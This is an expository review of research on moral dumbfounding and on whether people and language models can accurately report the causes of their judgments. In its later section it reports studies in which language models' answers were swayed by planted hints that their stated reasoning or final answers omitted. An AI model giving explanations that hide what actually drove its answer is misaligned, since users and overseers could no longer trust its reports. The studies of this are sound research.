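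In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for their judgment. They gave 53 undergraduates three surveys over several weeks. In the first, 68% condemned Julie and Mark. Four weeks later, the students said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed, and whether they could believe that the siblings' act had done no harm.

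Fourteen students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. They were the only students with no apparent reason to condemn the act, and only four of them had condemned it, compared with 32 of the other 39 (82%). This suggests that most people who lack a reason to condemn the act don't condemn it, although the estimate is rough with only 14 people.

The researchers interviewed the four. One woman withdrew her verdict, and another gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable. One man said that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The last man acknowledged the contradiction and kept both views. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which is not significantly greater than zero.

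That test adds little because a single real case already shows that the rate is not zero, and with 53 people the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 10%. McHugh, McGann and colleagues also criticize the interviews in their reply, *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020). They point out that the interviewer pressed people to be consistent, and that without this step the result would have been 4 in 53, significantly greater than zero. Social pressure might make some people look reasonable, just as it might make others look dumbfounded. But at least one of the four had a reply that didn't depend on pressure, since the man who had been reporting society's view never condemned the act himself.

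The surveys also bear on whether people condemn the act because it disgusts them. Students who reported more nausea, gagging and loss of appetite were somewhat more likely to condemn it. But when the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would suffer, these reactions no longer significantly predicted condemnation, while that belief did.

### Condemning the risk

People who accept every detail of the story can still object that Julie and Mark took a risk, since the siblings couldn't have known that everything would turn out well. We likewise condemn drunk drivers even when they get home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) develop this objection in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* and note that an interviewer who insists that no harm occurred hasn't answered it.

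The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins to get a wider spread of verdicts. In the first experiment, 238 Americans rated how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the woman who ate part of a cadaver. Two further experiments, with 205 and 200 people, gave correlations between 0.54 and 0.63 across six stories.

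In these two experiments, people also rated how disgusted they felt. In five of the six stories, disgust correlated more strongly with the verdict than risk did. For the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. This seems to conflict with what Royzman and colleagues found, but they asked about physical reactions such as gagging. People also use the word "disgusted" to express moral disapproval, so the correlation may be stronger partly because the disgust ratings restated the verdict.

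Correlations can't show whether perceived risk leads people to condemn an act or the other way round, so Stanley and colleagues ran a final experiment with 636 people. Some read about three harms that could have happened, such as damage to the cousins' relationship. Others read about three neutral ways things could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a seven-point scale, reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cadaver.

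So attention to risk affects the verdict, though the effects are small (0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations). People who had read only about neutral changes still condemned both acts, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that condemnation came from risks they had thought of on their own. Stanley and colleagues didn't challenge anyone's reasons, so they didn't test whether people who appear dumbfounded are the ones who care about risk.

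They suggest that people may judge by risk but find it hard to say so. If so, some dumbfounded people resemble those who followed the intention principle without being able to state it. But many people in the original interviews could state the reason. They mentioned dangers such as inbreeding or emotional damage, then gave up that reason when the interviewer replied that nothing bad had happened.

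### From interviews to questionnaires

Björklund and colleagues had no agreed measure of dumbfounding, and for years nobody repeated their interviews. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated them in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, then developed a version that people could complete on a computer. Participants judge a story, read a series of counterarguments, and then reach what the researchers call the critical slide. There, participants who read about Julie and Mark are asked how there can be anything wrong with what the two did, since it harmed nobody. They choose from three answers: "There is nothing wrong with it", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The researchers count those who choose the second answer as dumbfounded.

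Counting only people who gave this answer, they found dumbfounding in 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample. When they also counted people who wrote an unsupported declaration, the figures rose to 32% and 24%.

A questionnaire has no interviewer, so dumbfounding is harder to blame on politeness or deference to authority. But the critical slide still asserts that nobody was harmed, which suggests that harm is off limits as a reason. People who say they have a reason must type it on the next page, so those who want to finish quickly may say they can't think of one.

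If so, admissions should be fairly common even for a story that offers plenty of reasons. We can check this against a later study, *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the questionnaire to Chinese students, Indian adults and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Everyone in the table below judged the Heinz dilemma and a footbridge case like Frank's. The Chinese and Indian groups also judged the incest and cadaver stories. The researchers replaced these two stories for the third group to avoid giving offence. One replacement was about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then breaks the promise, and the other was about a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it.

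McHugh and his co-authors reported the share of their whole sample who said they couldn't think of a reason. But only someone who condemns an act can be dumbfounded about it, so the table gives that share among only those who called the act wrong on the critical slide.

| Sample | Heinz | Footbridge | Incest (or broken promise) | Cadaver (or dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 9 of 31 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 13 of 37 (35%) |
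| India (181 people) | 20 of 132 (15%) | 47 of 140 (34%) | 33 of 109 (30%) | 44 of 148 (30%) |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253 people) | 30 of 153 (20%) | 48 of 174 (28%) | 22 of 66 (33%) | 41 of 171 (24%) |

In the Indian sample, participants admitted having no reason about twice as often for incest and the cadaver as for Heinz, which fits the original finding. In the small Chinese sample, the rates were almost the same. In every group, at least 15% of those who condemned Heinz said they couldn't think of a reason, although they could have said that stealing is wrong. Some may have been dumbfounded after reading the counterarguments, and others may have chosen that answer to finish quickly. Either way, counting admissions only for incest probably overstates how many are due to that story in particular.

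According to the 2025–26 lecture slides, earlier work by McHugh and colleagues showed a similar pattern. The interviews separated the stories fairly well, but the computer studies did not separate them robustly. The lecturer suspects the online versions didn't really work and concludes that dumbfounding probably occurs but that the evidence is "not rock solid".

The footbridge case produced the highest rate in the Indian sample. It is also the case in which many people in the train study couldn't say what set Frank's act apart from Denise's. But respondents to the questionnaire read about only one act and have to say what is wrong with it, given that it saves more lives. "He killed a man" would be a reason, and someone who can't answer the argument about numbers may still know that they object to the killing.

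The 2023 results show that people outside the West also make admissions of this kind. As a share of the whole sample, 17% of the Chinese students and 18% of the Indian adults gave the dumbfounded answer about incest, close to the 16% and 20% in the 2017 study. Royzman and colleagues had expected dumbfounding to be especially hard to find in more traditional societies, where people can appeal to authority, tradition and purity as well as harm. In India, people who scored higher on a scale of loyalty to a group and its hierarchy were more likely to give a reason against incest than to say they had none. This fits the idea, but it was one of many exploratory comparisons. The researchers also recruited the samples in different ways, and the questionnaire in China was in a different language, so the figures can't be used to rank countries.

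Another way to study dumbfounding is to make reasons harder to find. If people reach a verdict by intuition and search for reasons afterwards, a distracting task should increase dumbfounding without changing the verdict. Haidt and Björklund later reported this result from a second study, but their 2000 report doesn't include it. McHugh (2018) tested the idea more thoroughly in the thesis *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*. Four experiments gave people a distracting mental task, and three others tried to make reasons easier to find, two of them by encouraging people to take a more distant perspective. McHugh found only weak evidence across the seven experiments for the explanations tested.

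### How many people are left without a reason?

Royzman and colleagues excluded anyone who endorsed a reason, whether or not the reason had influenced the verdict. McHugh and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2020 paper with two friends, John and Pat. Pat turns down a swim because it would be too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat agrees. Pat endorses this reason, but it isn't why he declined.

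They therefore ran three questionnaire studies about Julie and Mark and applied several rules for deciding who had a reason. Under the rule used by Royzman and colleagues, people had a reason if they doubted that the act was harmless or agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. Under a second rule, they also had to mention the same reason in their own words when they first explained their verdict. The last two studies added a third rule for reasons about harm, which people had to apply consistently by also condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The table gives the share of the whole sample that counted as dumbfounded under each rule.

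| Who counts as dumbfounded | Study 1 (110 people) | Study 2 (111 people) | Study 3 (502 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who said it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason | 18.2% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Only those who endorsed neither reason | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Only those who did not both endorse and mention a reason | 7.3% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, but a reason about harm counts only if applied consistently | – | 9.0% | 13.7% |

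The two research groups' results in the second row are similar. Eleven of the 723 people in the three studies, or 1.5%, said they had no reason and endorsed neither of the two reasons offered, compared with 1.9% for Royzman and colleagues. The dispute is about whether that row excludes too many people.

McHugh and colleagues argue that it does, because more than half of those who saw nothing wrong with the act also endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it (12 of 22, 20 of 36 and 66 of 125). People can clearly endorse a reason without reaching the matching verdict. Under the second rule, only 5% to 8% of the people who saw nothing wrong counted as having a reason to condemn the act, and the researchers take this as a sign that the rule is more accurate. But people who approve of an act are unlikely to volunteer a reason against it, so the second rule was almost bound to produce a lower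 figure. The lower figure is little evidence about the people who condemned the act, who are the ones who might be dumbfounded.

The consistency test is even harder to defend. Only one of the 111 people in Study 2 condemned all three kinds of risky activity. A person can accept the risks of boxing, where fighters train for the danger and rules limit it, and still think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for one night of sex. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower principles about harm, which their questions can't rule out.

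How common dumbfounding is therefore depends on what counts as having no reason. If it means keeping a verdict while admitting to having no reason to offer, dumbfounding is fairly common. Between 16% and 20% of people in the Western samples did this when judging the Julie and Mark case, although some may have been hurrying or may have thought their real reasons were not allowed. If it means believing nothing that could justify the verdict, the rate falls to about 2%, and the original interviews greatly overstated how common dumbfounding is. The original definition also requires people to be puzzled, which may lower the rate further. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some students were flustered, but that others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly replied that they couldn't explain their verdict.

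A third possibility is that people have reasons they believe in, but none of these reasons influenced the verdict. The figures between 7% and 14% are attempts to measure this, but they depend on what people happen to write down and what they think of boxing. A better test would vary how risky the act appears, see whose verdicts change, and then ask the same people for their reasons. Stanley and colleagues varied how risky the act appeared, but they compared groups of people and didn't ask anyone to justify a verdict.

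## Experiments in which the true cause of the answer is known

Researchers can detect a false explanation directly by arranging for something to influence people's answers, asking for their reasons, and checking whether anyone mentions the influence. If it changed someone's answer and the person cites something else, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. With paired cases, by contrast, researchers have to infer what people were responding to from a pattern of verdicts, which noise can obscure.

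Comparison with people who don't receive the planted cause shows whether the cause affects a group's answers, but usually not whether it changed any one person's answer. If 10% of people give an answer without a cue and 20% give it with the cue, about half of the cued people who give that answer would have given it anyway, and the ordinary reasons they give may be true.

### Detergents, cords and stockings

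In an experiment reported in 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent. That pair made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

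When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To see whether these students knew or were guessing, the researchers divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. If people knew, this ratio should be close to 100% for each word, but it ranged from 0% to 244%.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, also suggests that correct reports can be guesses. People had to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically soon thought of making a pendulum. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had helped them. But some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint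 he had found useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Experiments with planted causes are therefore better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones.

In the stockings study, 52 passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. The researchers discovered this effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the stockings.

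*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this study tests the wrong kind of knowledge. Through introspection, people might learn about the process of deciding without learning what caused it to go as it did. For example, a shopper may correctly remember comparing the pairs and settling on the last one, but not know why the last one had an advantage.

Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

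People do much better when they report on things they have deliberately compared. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with the person's own report. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some people had used only one attribute, which made an accurate report easy, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them. Participants also described how they had chosen more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they weren't only inferring their preferences from what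 they had chosen.

These results are consistent with the stockings study, because people consider the kitchen when choosing a home, but nobody regards a stocking's position on a table as a reason to buy it. Among moral principles, the action principle may be more like the kitchen, and the contact principle, which many people disown, may be more like the stocking's position.

### Disgust planted by hypnosis

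In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) planted a cause of moral judgments by hypnotising people to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the other half. Everyone then read stories and rated how wrong and how disgusting the acts in them were, from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. For example, a congressman either "will take bribes from" or "is often bribed by" the tobacco lobby. Each word was neutral for half of the participants, so the wording itself can't explain the results.

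The researchers analysed responses only from people who had forgotten the instruction, 45 of 64 in the first experiment and 63 of 94 in the second. The second experiment added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. In it, Dan, a student council representative, "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students.

| Stories | Disgust without the word | Disgust with the word | Wrongness without the word | Wrongness with the word |
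|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrongful acts, first experiment | 43.1 | 68.0 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Six wrongful acts, second experiment | 50.7 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| Dan and the student council | 2.3 | 20.9 | 2.7 | 14.0 |

Some people who condemned Dan found reasons. One wrote that "he's up to something" and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob". Others gave no reason, as in the interviews about Julie and Mark, and wrote that they didn't know why it was wrong but it just was. One person who remembered the instruction admitted wondering about the disgust and then making up a reason for it.

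Wheatley and Haidt quote only a few of these comments and don't report how many people wrote something similar. The effect on verdicts was also modest. In the second experiment, the word raised wrongness ratings for the six acts by less than four points, a difference that was significant on one statistical test but not on another. Even with the word present, the average rating of Dan was close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale. Critics have also questioned whether findings that link disgust to moral judgment replicate.

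Even the remark that Dan is up to something may be partly correct. The disgust may have made the story seem suspicious, and that suspicion may have raised the rating. The person would then be correctly reporting one step of the process but leaving out what started it. But the suspicion may also have come after the verdict, and as with the added assumptions in the train study, we can't tell which came first.

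### Defending the opposite opinion

A Swedish team used a magic trick to get people to explain opinions they had not expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

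The statements to be reversed were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had marked 9 for forbidding surveillance now had that 9 beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked people to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

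Participants corrected 47% of the reversals or said in the debriefing that something had felt wrong, and 69% of them missed at least one. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at either end of the scale.

Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each one supported. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the side opposite their original opinion on at least one reversed statement.

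This experiment can show that an explanation is false without showing the true cause. If someone marked that surveillance should be forbidden, an argument for permitting it can't be what led them to that answer. But some participants, like Swati in the stockings example, may only have been giving good reasons for an opinion they now believed they held. The figure of 53% may therefore overstate how many people gave a false account of how they reached their judgment.

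Hall and colleagues consider the objection that people who miss a reversal never had a real opinion. They reply that the unnoticed reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these people had not just marked the middle. If we dismissed such answers, we would have to dismiss much other survey research too. But a person can choose a number well away from the middle without having thought much about a question, and many of these questions have good arguments on both sides.

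The results also challenge the view that moral verdicts come from gut feelings. The researchers point out that a reversed statement should have felt wrong to people with a strong intuition against it. Many accepted it, and arguing for it may have helped form their new opinion. The hypnosis experiments suggest that a feeling can lead people to a verdict they then try to justify, but here people produced reasons simply because they mistakenly believed a verdict was their own.

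### Hints that change a model's answer

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a planted cause, so they have a comparison for each answer and not only for a group. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention them. The result resembles that of the stockings experiment, though the models are long out of date.

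Later work studied reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The 498 questions covered academic subjects and graduate-level science. There were six types of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, information in metadata and information obtained unethically. The total of 41,832 runs matches every model answering every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint.

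The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Among these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that played on their tendency to agree with users, but 35.5% of those that played on a tendency to be consistent. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

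The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints about agreeing with users, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). The gap between the best and worst models is too large for the choice of method to explain, but smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

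Where one looks for an explanation matters even more. A reasoning model's chain of thought is often separate from the answer it then writes for the user. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same set of questions and hints, found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B but 92.5%, among the highest, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, even though that model had acknowledged hints most often in its reasoning.

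Young concludes that models recognise a hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in their answers. That may be too strong, since an answer is a short text for a reader and leaves out most of what came before it. A keyword search also counts mentions of a hint even where the model goes on to say that it reached the same answer independently. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets an incomplete explanation.

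A model that mentions a hint may not be reporting the hint's influence on its answer. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that a hint can change the answer and can separately cause the model to write about the hint, simply because it is in the prompt. The model would then have mentioned the hint even if it had made no difference to the answer. They call this causal bypassing because the report bypasses the process it seems to describe. As with Maier's cords, a failure to mention an influential hint is therefore easier to interpret than a mention of one.

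Some failures to report a hint's influence may be misleading too. Any small change to the prompt can change a model's answer to a hard question. If the model switches at random to one of the three other options, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time, and the hint's content may then have had no influence to report.

### Planting preferences in a model

Unlike a hint, which is a single event, a principle governs many verdicts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to planting a principle. They gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, many arbitrary preferences through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

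The researchers invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. They put the attributes on a common scale and computed a score for each option:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

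Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes and w₁ to w₅ are the chooser's weights. The chooser takes the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 60 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in those attributes. The first has more floor area, by half the range of that attribute, and the second has higher ceilings, by half the range of ceiling heights. The extra floor area lowers the first condo's score by 40 and the higher ceilings raise the second's by 30, so Macbeth chooses the second.

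The models trained on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all. The training data contained the options and the choices but never the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each chooser and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being, for example, Macbeth choosing between two condos, and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute without saying which condo it would pick. The model therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its choices. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each chooser.

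The model also could not succeed by common sense, because the random weights made Macbeth as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked for the same reports from the original models, which had not trained on the choices. The table shows how closely each set of weights matched, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
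|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and the trained model's weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, after training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports contain information about the preferences, but they aren't precise. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the weights. Part of the mismatch may come from the estimates, because 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly. But the planted weights matched the same estimates far better than the reports did, so most of the mismatch must come from the reports.

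The last row comes from a second round of fine-tuning, on correct reports for 50 of the choosers. The researchers tested the models on the other 50, then repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped. Every chooser's weights were random, so correct reports about Thor contained no information about Macbeth. The models must already have contained more information about Macbeth's weights than their first reports revealed. Training on reporting helped the models report this information, perhaps by improving their access to it or by teaching them to express it properly on a scale from −100 to 100.

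The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not planted. For 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models relied on their own ideas of what the character would like. After the training on reporting, the correlation between their reports and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for questioning models about preferences from their ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model might also guess from common sense what Jean Valjean would want.

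Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with people, whose reports in the study of homes reached a correlation of about 0.80. But the people had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while the models reported in a fresh conversation. The figure for people is also an average of each person's separate correlation, while the figures for models pool all the choosers.

### Does the model look up a fact about itself?

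A model can describe its decisions accurately without observing them. While learning to choose small condos for Macbeth, it may also have stored the fact that Macbeth likes small condos. When asked, it could retrieve this fact as it retrieves the capital of France. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but note that it leaves this possibility open. Plunkett and colleagues had also acknowledged it, and take no position on whether their models introspect.

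The objection is more plausible because the models had to imagine being Macbeth, and they could answer just as well from a stored fact about a character as from one about themselves. Similarly, a person who has read many of a friend's restaurant orders may know that the friend avoids fish without any special insight into the friend's mind.

Singh and colleagues also question how privileged the models' access to the weights is. An observer can't guess the weights from the question alone, but can estimate them by asking the model to make many choices, as the researchers did.

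Whether the reports come from a stored fact matters most when circumstances change. Morris and Plunkett imagine a model that has become risk-seeking through fine-tuning and has also stored the statement that it is risk-seeking. If it stopped being risk-seeking, it would still describe itself that way. A report that depended on the preference itself would change with the preference, and would be more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. A true stored fact is enough for someone who only wants to know how a model chooses today.

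A replication, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), gives some evidence about how the reports arise. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 such characters. Models of every size learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated with the planted weights at about 0.9. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models even tended to point in the wrong direction, which the researchers can't explain.

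The researchers then adjusted the training of the largest model and tracked its progress. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the planted weights well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. So a model, like a person, can follow a preference for some time before it can state it.

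This delay counts against the simplest version of the objection, which is that a model automatically stores a description of its choices when it learns to make them. The model could still store a description later, so Atkinson and colleagues examined the models' internal computation. They found that choosing and reporting shared more computation in models with accurate reports. Their main model is not typical, because they picked its training settings from 15 random combinations partly for the accuracy of its reports.

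### From condos to moral verdicts

The results on hints and consumer choices apply only partly to moral verdicts. A hint is an outside influence that doesn't belong in a good explanation of a chemistry answer, so explanations usually fail by omitting it. A moral principle, however, concerns a feature of the case itself. A model that condemns Frank is likely to mention that he pushed the man, because that is what the story is about, and may do so even if the pushing didn't affect its verdict. Researchers studying moral verdicts therefore have to check whether the stated reasons had any effect, as well as whether the explanation omits a cause.

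The kind of influence may also affect whether a model reports it. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If something similar happens with moral influences, how often a model acknowledges one will be a poor guide to how often it acknowledges others.

Reporting is easier in the consumer experiments than it would be in ethics. The question names the five attributes, so the model only has to put a number on each, while someone asked about Ned and Oscar has to find the relevant feature first. The effects of the attributes also simply add together, whereas contact and harm as a means may matter mainly in combination. And in ethics a model can give a conventional reason from its training texts, but the random weights in the condo experiment made such reasons useless.

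A direct test would plant moral preferences in a model and then ask the model about them. Two studies have done the first half of this test, planting moral priorities and measuring choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o into a "rational" and a "moral" version and compared their choices with those of people in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about moral dilemmas. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) edited a model's parameters and compared its recommendations on matched cases, which varied the strength of a commitment and the difference in how many people each option would benefit.

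*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) comes closer to the second half. It compared how models assessed themselves morally before and after fine-tuning on bad trivia answers or bad code, in six areas including care, loyalty and purity. The average score moved from −0.32 in the original models to 0.04 after the trivia and −0.03 after the code. Self-descriptions thus changed with training that had altered the models' behaviour, and shifted again when researchers realigned the models. But a general sense of being better or worse is much vaguer than a principle, and doesn't show whether a model could report that it treats harm by contact as worse than harm at a distance.

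No published study seems to have trained precise moral weights into a model and then asked the model to report them. Researchers could adapt the condo experiment to do this by drawing random weights for contact, intention, action and a few other features, then fine-tuning a model on the resulting verdicts. Some of the weights should go against ordinary morality. For example, a model trained to judge harm caused as a side effect worse than harm used as a means would be wrong if it explained its verdicts by reciting the doctrine of double effect. Researchers could first ask the model why it judged two cases differently, and only then show it a list of features to weight. The two steps would separately test whether the model can state a principle and whether it can recognise one.

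Models might refuse to answer, as those in the Moral Machine study often did at first when given the dilemmas. A preference learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples may also be easier or harder for a model to report than one it absorbed over its whole training. To study the moral preferences models already have, researchers still need to estimate them from the models' choices and compare them with the reasons the models give.

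## Comparing the reasons models give with the choices they make

Researchers can find out which features of a case change a model's verdicts by giving the model the same kind of paired cases that Cushman and colleagues gave to people, and repeating each one hundreds of times.

### Do models follow the three principles?

Like people, models endorse diverting a trolley more often than pushing a man in front of it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave both cases to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and collected 100 answers for each version of a question. One version described the case and asked a "Should I" question. Another only named the dilemma and asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing one person to save five.

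| Model | Lever, "Should I?" | Push, "Should I?" | Lever, "permissible?" | Push, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 71 | 100 | 53 |
| o3 | 94 | 43 | 97 | 9 |

Every model favoured the lever more often than the push, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. GPT-4o-mini never recommended the push but almost always called it permissible. Those answers could be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being advisable. But o3 recommended the push in 43% of answers and called it permissible in only 9%, which is much harder to reconcile.

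Models also explain the difference between the cases more readily than most people in the train study did. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), most of the models distinguished the two cases, citing intention, personal agency and the wrongness of using a person as an instrument. In an example from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 forbade the push because it uses the stranger as a mere means, unlike redirecting an existing threat.

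Hauser and colleagues would have counted that answer as sufficient. But Frank's case also involves contact, so the model's verdict may have depended on the word "push" rather than on the principle it cited.

The best-controlled test of the intention principle in models is now mainly of historical interest. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write dilemmas from a template that separately varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. In one dilemma, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. The researchers gave 80 of these dilemmas to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

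People and both models rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect. In people, the difference was only 0.09 points on the rating scale, consistent with the small effects in earlier studies. GPT-4 was less reliable when it had to write stories that drew this distinction. When it wrote both versions of a story in one response, it often failed to distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had it write them separately.

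Neither people nor models clearly followed the action principle in this study. If anything, people rated harmful acts as slightly more permissible than omissions. But the omissions were unusual. Noor, for example, failed to stop a colleague from renovating the park, and someone who thinks colleagues should be left to do their jobs may judge this differently from failing to stop a train.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a strong preference for inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, they compared people with four models from 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and the models judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas,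 the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The preference persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people showed no such bias.

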